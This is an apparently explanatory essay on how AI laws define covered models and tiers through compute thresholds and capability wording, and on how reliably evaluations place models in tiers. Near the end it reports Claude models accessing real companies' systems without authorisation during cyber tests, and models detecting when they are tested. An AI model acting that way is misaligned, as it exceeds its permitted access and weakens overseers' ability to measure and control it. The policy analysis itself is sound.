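Many companies fine-tune a base model whose parameters another company has published, instead of training a large model from scratch. Curl reads SB 53 as counting the compute used to train the base model as well as the compute used to fine-tune it. He gives the example of Airbnb, a holiday rental company that makes extensive use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might count as a frontier developer.

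The text can also be read to exclude Airbnb, because the California Legislature defined a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb did not use the computing power that trained Qwen. However, the legislature's counting rule includes both the "original training run" and later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. A single court ruling could settle this point of law for everyone.

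A company like Airbnb could understand the rule perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it was breaking it. According to Curl, Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither a company that builds on Qwen nor a regulator may know whether the total passes 10^26. Alibaba presumably knows the number, so this is a doubt about proof rather than vagueness in the rule, and the prosecution would have to resolve it.

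Under a more practical rule from the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed substitute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an original model in the EU's upper tier, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company then mainly has to measure its own compute, although it still needs to know the original model's tier.

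California's legislature passed a rule of this type in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe, it would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Airbnb could then have determined from its own accounts whether a model it fine-tuned was covered.

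California may still revise SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### When a developer enters the tier

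Because SB 53 covers developers who have begun training and intend to pass the threshold, its duties can start on the first day of a run. A developer knows its own plans, so it has fair warning. If it planned to stop at 9×10^25 operations but went over because the chips worked better than expected, it would be covered only when the total passed 10^26.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, copies most of California's definition but leaves out the reference to intention. It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Halfway through a training run, no such model exists yet, so it is unclear whether the company is covered from the first day, once the total passes the threshold, or only when training ends. The definition also refers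 to "subsection (l)" in a list whose items are numbered rather than lettered. The drafters must mean paragraph 12, since l is the twelfth letter.

The bill combines the compute threshold with tests of company size. Both amounts cover the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model |
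| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay for continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Breaches of these duties carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The financial tests require some judgement, such as which salaries are "attributable to" AI development, but auditors routinely handle such questions. The spending test would probably keep a company like Airbnb out of the upper tiers. It would be less effective in the bottom tier, where any company that passes the compute threshold has to publish a report.

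A company's size tier can change on the first day of any month. A company that becomes a large frontier developer has at least 90 days to publish its framework and arrange an audit. A company that first passes the compute threshold has no such period for the basic duty, because it must publish its report no later than the model's release. If it discovers just before release that its total is 1.01×10^26, it must delay the release or break the law.

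Obernolte's bill would allow a Commerce Department official to raise the thresholds but not lower them, so an official's change could not put a developer in a higher tier. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to duties that arise later.

### A presumption the developer can challenge

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

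A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, for example with benchmark results well below those of the leading models. The burden is on the provider, and the Commission will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards against misuse do not help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than a sign that there is none.

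The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments and, if it accepts them, end only when it informs the provider. A provider that ignores the duties because it is confident its model is harmless has still broken the rules for the period before the decision, even if it turns out to be right. That is tolerable when the penalty is an administrative fine, because it keeps enforcement simple. Under a criminal statute with the same design, a court could convict someone over a model that officials had since agreed to remove from the tier.

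The EU AI Act also covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if they have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate such models. The Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A provider below the threshold therefore cannot rely on the compute figure alone, since its duties also depend on a judgement about capability.

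### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Even a perfectly drafted rule for counting training compute might catch the wrong companies. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Each of these relationships is loose, and the danger also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

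Developers can get more capability without more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can cut the training compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. They also estimate that a developer can often get similar performance, within limits, with about a hundredth of the training compute if the model uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute when it answers questions. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines count that later compute as training. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. If they are even approximately right, a company with a dangerous model could stay in tier 1 while a rival faced prosecution over a less capable model that it had trained inefficiently.

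Legislators have reduced the second risk by limiting their rules to general-purpose models. A model that can only forecast the weather or play chess falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it took to train. But this limit reintroduces words that need interpreting. To count as a frontier model under SB 53, for instance, a model must be trained on "a broad data set" and be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A large chatbot plainly fits that description, but it is less clear that a model trained on enormous amounts of genetic data does, even though it could be among the more dangerous models.

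Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model passes the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The law may require some precautions from the start, so long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take a similar view of thresholds in general, calling them "often imperfect but necessary". They advise legislators to plan for replacing the metric, as well as the threshold value, if it stops working.

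Heim and Koessler add that criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. They are discussing laws that respond to harm after it has happened, and there the point is hard to dispute, since a death caused with a small model is no less serious than one caused with a large model. The remark does not directly cover a crime of ignoring precautions before harm occurs, but such a crime does fall under their broader principle that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be.

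Criminal law contains some crude thresholds. A driver just over the legal alcohol limit commits an offence even if they are driving well, and most people accept this because the limit is easy to enforce and the usual penalty is modest. A similar argument supports punishing a company that knows its model's training compute has passed 10^26 operations and conceals this from the regulator. A long prison sentence for releasing a model is much harder to justify if the prosecution has proven only the size of its training run.

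The filter approach would also make the 30% margin less of a problem. If passing the threshold meant sending a notice and running some tests, the developer with an estimate of 9×10^25 could do both to be safe. Months of delay or expensive security requirements would instead give it a strong reason to settle every doubtful counting question in its own favour.

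## Capability wording as the trigger

Because training compute is a rough guide to danger, a legislature may prefer to describe the dangerous ability itself. The Institute for Law and AI weighs up this approach in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). A definition based on capabilities still works when developers learn to build equally able models with less compute. But capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and usually nobody can measure them until training has finished. This makes them an awkward trigger for offences that cover development, as those in both the British draft and the American summary would.

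Under *Williams*, the wording must at least make clear what fact the prosecution has to prove. Two other U.S. Supreme Court decisions, one on abortion and one on drugs, show how judges treat a criminal duty that depends on an inexact scientific category.

### A foetus that "may be viable"

Pennsylvania's Abortion Control Act of 1974 required doctors to decide before an abortion whether the foetus was viable, meaning able to live outside the womb, with artificial aid if necessary. If it was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable", the doctor had to take the same care to preserve its life as for a baby meant to be born, and to use the method most likely to deliver it alive, unless the woman's life or health required another. A doctor who failed to do this could be prosecuted under the state's homicide law.

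John Franklin, an obstetrician, and others sued before the law took effect. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held these provisions void for vagueness by six votes to three. "Sufficient reason" could mean reason enough for the doctor in charge or for a panel of experts, who might have skills and equipment that an ordinary practice lacked. "May be viable" was also unclear. The statute listed it alongside "viable", so it had to mean something different, perhaps an earlier stage of pregnancy when survival was only a remote possibility.

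Under the statute, a doctor could also be guilty without being at fault in judging viability. The justices called the statute "little more than" a trap for people acting in good faith. Doctors had to estimate viability from the woman's account of her last period, a rough guess at the foetus's weight, her general health and the facilities available. Even doctors who agreed on the chance of survival could disagree on whether the foetus was viable. One witness put the threshold for viability at a 5% chance of survival, or at least 2% or 3%. Two others put it at 10%, and a fourth thought it misleading to use a percentage.

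The Court did not object to professional judgement as such, and had earlier upheld a law that relied on a doctor's own "best clinical judgment". It left open whether a clearly drafted version of the Pennsylvania law would also need proof of bad faith.

AI developers can't rely on the case too heavily. The justices were especially strict because the law threatened what was then a constitutional right. A company building a dangerous model would probably have no comparable right, unless it persuaded a court that the law restricted its speech.

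### Drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones

Chemists can often alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result as a substance not on the government's lists. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the usual reading, an unlisted substance counts as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists and its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater. A seller's claim that the substance has such an effect can also meet the second requirement. The rule applies only to substances intended for human consumption.

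Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that produce effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up", and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some were labeled "not for human consumption" or as free of certain banned drugs. A jury convicted him on nine counts.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge should also have told the jury that the prosecution had to prove McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. The prosecution could show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistake had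 made a difference.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing which substance one is selling is always enough. He invited readers to say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his narrower reading. The Court briefly rejected this argument because it considered the text unambiguous, and it added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness. It did not examine the words "substantially similar" in detail, so the case supports broad wording less strongly than its outcome suggests.

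Still, the Act has an advantage over Pennsylvania's law because its comparison has a fixed reference point. Chemists may disagree about whether two structures are substantially similar, but they can look up the structure of the listed drug. A seller's own words can also help prove knowledge, and an AI company that advertised a model as better than human experts would give prosecutors similar evidence.

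California's legislators came close to an analogue rule for AI. According to *Legal Considerations*, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained with that much compute could still differ, but the test at least specified the kind of model and the year for the comparison. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

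### The British definition of superintelligence

Under clause 3 of the May draft, an "artificial superintelligence system" must be able to cause serious damage to national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the British armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. ControlAI included no test of intelligence and no comparison with people in the definition, so a program that could only break into police and military networks might qualify. English judges sometimes use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to interpret its definition. They might exclude such a program because of the word "superintelligence", but a developer could not be sure that they would.

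The word "can" leaves open how much human help the system may have. For example, it is unclear whether clause 3 covers a program that could not get past the intelligence services alone, but that a hostile state's hackers could use to do so. The draft requires a system to act "independently" for some purposes, but not in clause 3.

Parliament has used similar language before. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows a life sentence for an unauthorised computer act that causes serious damage to national security or creates a significant risk of it. A jury in a section 3ZA case considers what a particular act did or risked, whereas a jury under clause 3 would have to decide what a system could do if somebody released it or it escaped, quite possibly when it had never attacked anyone.

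The answer would also depend on how well the authorities could defend themselves. Much of the information about those defences is secret, so a developer might know everything about its own model and still be unable to tell whether the intelligence services could stop it. The government could also change whether the model met the definition by changing its defences. Viability in *Colautti* similarly depended partly on the hospital, but a doctor could at least find out what equipment the hospital had.

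The American decisions would not bind a British court. A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but it could interpret clause 3 narrowly. If that failed, a higher court could declare the clause incompatible with Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but the clause would remain in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

### Precursor skills and "material" improvements

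Nobody could safely run a full test of whether a model can overcome the British army, so the draft also regulates four "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is approaching that capability. The minister may add others.

| Skill in clause 5 | What the system must be able to do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks | How well defended the target must be |
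| Manipulation | Lead people into acts that a reasonable person would foresee as seriously harmful | How often it must succeed, and with what kind of people |
| Acquiring money | Obtain enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources | The amount, since a few pounds will buy some services |
| Developing dangerous technology | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to the public or national security | Whether ordinary vehicles count, since the examples include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm" |

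The system must have each skill "independently", but a person may still supply resources, carry out the system's instructions or play a nominal part, so long as nobody has meaningful control over the important steps. A hacking tool would probably meet this test if its user only chose a target and pressed start.

The draft treats the skills as matters of degree, with no minimum level for any of them, and attaches legal consequences to a "material improvement". Under clause 13(2), an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, based on the evidence reasonably available at the relevant time.

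This is better than Pennsylvania's wording in one respect, because it makes clear that the standard is an expert's view, not the developer's. It also seems to protect developers against later discoveries. If "the relevant time" means the time of training or release, the score of 26 that testers obtained six months later in the invented case would not count.

But "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "material". Suppose the developer's previous model solved 14 of the 40 tasks and the new one solves 17. One expert might attribute the difference to chance, while another might think it important because the three extra tasks involved a kind of attack that no earlier model could carry out. The draft does not settle which opinion prevails. The doctors in *Colautti* disagreed in much the same way about what chance of survival made a fetus viable, giving figures from 2% to 10%.

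It is also unclear what the expert should compare the model with. The baseline could be the developer's last model, the same model before its latest update, or the best model already on the market. If each version is compared only with the one before it, a developer could turn a model with weak hacking ability into a highly capable one through many small updates, none of them a material improvement. If the baseline is the model before any training, almost every useful model would show a material improvement. More testing can't resolve this uncertainty, because it is about what the law means.

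An English court might still treat "meaningful" as a question for the jury, as the court did with gross negligence in *Misra*. Jurors would have expert witnesses, but less personal experience to draw on than when judging whether somebody was careless.

The word "material" mainly limits which precautions the minister may impose. It matters less for the offence in clause 13 than it first appears, because a developer can read the required precautions in the minister's regulations.

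It matters much more in clause 7, which carries a life sentence. Activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence include those "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill. A security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The company may have no interest in superintelligence, but the training is designed to improve the model's hacking. On a plain reading, the company commits the offence, and the draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. Under clause 8, a material improvement also leads the court to presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, which is one of the things the prosecution needs to prove recklessness.

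The definition of "material" in clause 13(2) applies only "for the purposes of this section", meaning clause 13. Clauses 7 and 8 refer back to clause 5, which defines the skills but not "material". A judge might borrow the definition from clause 13, but the accused could argue that the drafters deliberately limited it to that clause. ControlAI has therefore defined the word for an offence that leads to a fine but not for one that can lead to life imprisonment.

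### Equal to people "across a broad range"

One part of Sanders and Casar's definition covers AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", if they do so "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

The summary does not specify which humans a system is compared with, which tasks count, or how many tasks make a broad range. A system may translate Finnish better than almost everyone alive, because few people know Finnish, and still be worse than a professional translator. Existing chatbots outperform most people on many translation and programming tasks and exam questions. On the loosest reading, the permanent ban would cover products already on sale. The separate pause for "advanced AI" suggests that the sponsors mean something more powerful, but it does not show how much more powerful.

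The accompanying press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system that only matched human intelligence would be lawful under that wording but banned under the summary's. The press release also lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, whereas under the summary a new federal agency would supervise the removal of that ability. The bill's full text may resolve these conflicts.

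The ban extends to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the necessary capabilities. *Legal Considerations* records that President Biden's 2023 executive order used almost the same phrase to define the models it covered. But the order imposed reporting duties, not prison sentences, and let companies rely on its compute threshold until officials wrote a more detailed definition.

The phrase is meant to address elicitation. A model that scores poorly in its developer's test may still be covered if a simple change would make it score well. In the invented case, the later score of 26 would matter if the better elicitation was easy. But a large laboratory may find it easy to spend $50,000 on extra training, while an amateur may not. A change that was difficult at release may also become easy a year later, after somebody publishes the method. Like the "ordinary case" in *Johnson*, the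 phrase can require a court to judge something that has never happened.

The other part of the definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A court would probably read "undermining" narrowly, because it appears only as an example of how a system might disempower humanity. By itself, the word could also describe an effective propaganda tool.

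The comparison with people resembles the drug law in form, but it has no equivalent of the listed drug. It is closer in substance to *Colautti*, where specialists could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the legal word applied. A knowledge requirement would help developers who had no idea how capable their model was, but it would not fully solve the problem. The jury would still have to decide what the developer needed to know, for example that the model equalled an average adult at fifty tasks, or that it equalled a specialist at a thousand.

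### Italy's high-risk category

Prosecutors in Italy do not have to measure ability in this way, because the country's high-risk category depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The same language model may be high-risk when sold for ranking job applicants but not when sold for writing menus. Some cases are borderline, partly because the Act exempts some minor uses within the listed areas, but a lawyer can usually examine them before the product exists. A better prompt discovered later does not change the purpose for which the developer sold the system.

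This trigger would be much less useful to a legislature worried about superintelligence, because a system could have extremely dangerous abilities and still fall outside the category if its stated purpose was harmless.

A developer may also know which tier its system falls into without knowing what the law requires of it. In *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act*, a submission to the Italian parliament on the draft decree, Meta complained that judges would decide only after the event which safeguards were suitable, with no technical standard to guide them. Even a developer with full certification under the AI Act could face prosecution. Meta also feared that the undefined offence of "altering" a system might cover routine software updates, but it did not criticise the high-risk category as vague.

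Meta has an interest in weaker penalties, and it says little in its submission about how much the requirement of concrete danger narrows the offence. Its point about timing is harder to answer. Meta says the matching EU duties, whose postponement was still a proposal in June, have now been postponed until 2 December 2027.

### The dispute over exact thresholds

Some supporters of a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do, also want much more exact wording. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Katalina Hernández argues against defining the banned technology as whatever could lead to human extinction, because courts could not apply such a rule until it was too late. That criticism goes too far if applied to the British and American texts, which cover systems that have caused a disaster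 and also those that could. Courts would still have to rely on indirect evidence to establish what a system could do before it caused a disaster.

Hernández's model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An AI law would likewise name dangerous abilities that precede a catastrophe, and developers would be strictly liable for crossing these thresholds. Hernández offers three abilities as illustrations only: replicating autonomously, acquiring resources on a large scale, and deceiving systematically. As worded, they are no more exact than the precursor skills in the British draft.

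The post answers TsviBT, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer who had asked why fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem when the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. Hernández adds that companies would exploit any doubt, just as multinationals already arrange their taxes up to the edge of what is legal, and that a ban companies avoided 80% of the time would be useless. Hernández expected a ban to rely on fines, like the AI Act, which companies could treat as a business cost. The British and American proposals of 2026 carry prison sentences instead, which makes evasion less attractive but fair notice more important.

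TsviBT's question is a good one, because *Nash* shows that criminal law can tolerate matters of degree. But some of the law's apparent fuzziness is only difficulty of proof. A killer's intent is a fact, even if a jury struggles to establish it, whereas the number of tasks in a "broad range" is undetermined until the legislature or a court chooses one.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg figure to plan inspections because a state might be able to make a bomb from roughly that amount. Holding only 7 kg does not give a state permission to build one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon".

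One commenter on the post doubted the comparison for a more basic reason, which is that "we don't know the critical mass for the AGI". Physicists can work out how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction by firing neutrons at nuclei and measuring what happens, without setting off a bomb. AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict at what point a model becomes uncontrollable, and finding out by experiment could cause the accident the law is meant to prevent. A legislature can still choose a number, but only as a cautious guess.

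The same commenter had proposed reversing the definition, so that the ban would cover every system except those that developers can verify are incapable of being AGI. Another commenter objected that a similar rule for nuclear weapons would ban a glass of tap water. A reversed rule might give clear notice if officials published a list of exempt designs, but it would prohibit much harmless work.

A precise rule can also miss its purpose. Another commenter in the same discussion cited the US ban on assault weapons, which specified models and features but left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. Someone working in Tokyo defended vaguer rules, describing how Japan's tax authority punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. The authority also publishes answers to companies' questions, which gives them some guidance. That may work for tax, but an American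 criminal court would be much less willing to let officials decide afterwards that lawful conduct had broken the spirit of the law, for the reasons given in *Kolender*.

Hernández's argument for strict liability works best for thresholds like a weight of plutonium, which a careful person can measure in advance. A developer could test diligently for an ability such as deception and still get the tier wrong. Strict liability would then recreate the trap that the Court condemned in *Colautti*, even if the statute defined deception perfectly.

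### Known and unknown models

*Legal Considerations* discusses another kind of trigger, an "epistemic element", which depends on how well regulators understand a model. Under the American law on toxic substances, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency lists the chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and anyone who wants to manufacture an unlisted chemical needs the agency's clearance first. A chemical can count as "new" regardless of how toxic it is. Regulators could similarly move AI models out of the restricted class as they learn about them.

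A public list would give developers better notice than any of the capability phrases in the British and American texts, because developers could look up a model instead of predicting what an expert would think of it. The institute warns that an epistemic definition may be hard to apply without either a proxy for unknown capabilities or an official who classifies each model. Every newly trained model would be unlisted at first, so a criminal ban on releasing unlisted models would amount to a licensing system for the whole industry, unless legislators limited it to models above a certain size.

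The statute would still have to define when a model is the same as one on the list. Chemists can identify a substance by its structure, but developers update their models constantly. If every small change made a model new, a company could commit a crime by releasing a routine security fix. But if a model counted as the same however much it changed, a company could get a weak model onto the list and then train it into a dangerous one.

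## How reliably evaluations place a model in a tier

Someone has to test a model before placing it in a tier, whether the statute describes a dangerous ability or refers to a list of models that officials have cleared. Developers now do most of this testing themselves, under safety policies they wrote. Their decisions in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how the process would work if a prison sentence depended on it.

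### From a threat to a score

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm with the model and how. Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they choose tasks that stand in for parts of the attack. They try to bring out the model's full ability, score its attempts, and judge whether the results mean it has crossed the threshold.

The threat scenario behind an evaluation can bias its result. Testers who imagine a beginner working alone may miss a model that mainly helps experts. If they assume the beginner lacks only knowledge, a model that answers exam questions well will look more dangerous than it is, because the beginner may also lack equipment and practical skill.

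A set of tasks can be too easy to measure the strongest models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported, so METR regarded its measurements for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as unstable. A test with so few hard tasks may understate the capabilities of the models most likely to belong in a high tier.

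Tasks can also be too tidy, which pushes scores up. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model available at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's original task set. METR thought messiness accounted for part of the difference between its tasks and real work.

Scores will also be too high if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

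Weak elicitation makes scores too low, as in the invented case. Strong elicitation can make them too high if it includes extra training, because training a model on hacking exercises may teach it to hack. A court would then have to decide whether the model was already dangerous when the developer released it or became dangerous through the testers' training.

Safeguards can also affect a model's score. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect the access it gives approved security workers, not the default version. Anthropic offers one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable could therefore score low on a test where Mythos scores high, although the underlying model is the same.

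Testers may not even know what conditions they tested under, which would give a defence lawyer many questions to ask about their records. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the models online. A model with internet access might also look up a solution and score too high. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of affected tests, and the company later searched about 481 million, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

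A model's tier can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the model itself. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten on average has a 10% chance of success if testers allow one attempt and about a 65% chance if they allow ten. Models also often detect that they are being tested, which makes their scores weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

### What 17 out of 40 can show

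Suppose that the testers in the invented case avoided all these errors. The score of 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, would still depend on which 40 tasks they happened to choose. A confidence interval shows how much difference that could make. For a proportion, statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.425), n is the number of tasks (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.43 ± 0.15, or roughly 29% to 58%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh random tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate. The 50% threshold is well inside this interval, so testers cannot tell from this result which side of it the model is on.

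The later score of 26 is not conclusive either, because its interval, 49.5% to 78%, still includes the threshold, but barely. A model that would solve exactly half of the whole class would score 26 or more about 4% of the time.

A longer test would narrow the interval. If the score stayed at 42.5%, the top of the interval would fall below 50% at about 171 tasks. With 85 successes out of 200, the interval would be 36% to 49%. But a model with a true rate of 42.5% will often score higher by chance, so the interval from a 171-task test would exclude 50% only about half the time. The table gives the approximate number of tasks needed to raise that chance to 80%.

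| True success rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 42.5% | 350 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 48% | 4,900 |
| 49.9% | 2 million |

A few dozen tasks are therefore enough to place a model in a tier if it is far from the threshold. But a model close to the threshold would need more tasks than evaluators can practically produce, especially when each one takes an expert days to write and check.

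These figures optimistically assume that the tasks are independent random draws from the class. Suppose the 40 tasks consist of eight groups of five similar ones, and success on one task makes success on the others in its group much more likely (a correlation of 0.5). The test is then about as informative as 13 independent tasks, and the interval widens to 21–68%. If the statute instead named the 40 tasks as the whole test, there would be no sampling error, but developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks alone.

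A developer can also exploit chance by running several tests and reporting only the lowest score. A model that would solve 55% of the class belongs in tier 2, yet it would score below half on about 21% of random 40-task tests. With three such tests, the developer would have about an even chance of at least one result below the threshold. A court would therefore need to know about every test the developer ran.

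### A trial with 153 beginners

Leading AI models outperform experts on written tests of biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far of whether such models also help beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

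Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its most notable lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

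The trial could not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned, they combined the five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

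If the legal threshold were doubling a beginner's chance of success, the best estimate would be below it, but the data would also be consistent with a true effect above it. Neither a prosecutor nor a developer could prove which side of the threshold the models were on.

Elicitation was a problem here too. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, though doing so might have helped with work that depends partly on how cells look. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since beginners with better training or tools might get more out of the models.

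The trial could not have classified an individual model, because participants were free to switch between models from three companies. Two newer models became available to them before the eight weeks were over. The results appeared in February 2026 and covered models from summer 2025. The models of December 2026 are far more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that his company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

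### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

Developers classify a model as dangerous either because they conclude that it has crossed a threshold or because they can't rule this out and apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI classified Astra on both grounds within a month.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

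A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had evidence beyond test scores. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control outside the browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. During the test built from 20 recent flaws, it discovered and used two others that nobody had reported.

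This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to find it. It is less clear whether the evidence satisfies every word of the definition. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples concern a browser, the software inside a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could reasonably generalise from those examples when deciding how carefully to release a model, but a prosecutor might have to show jurors evidence about other systems.

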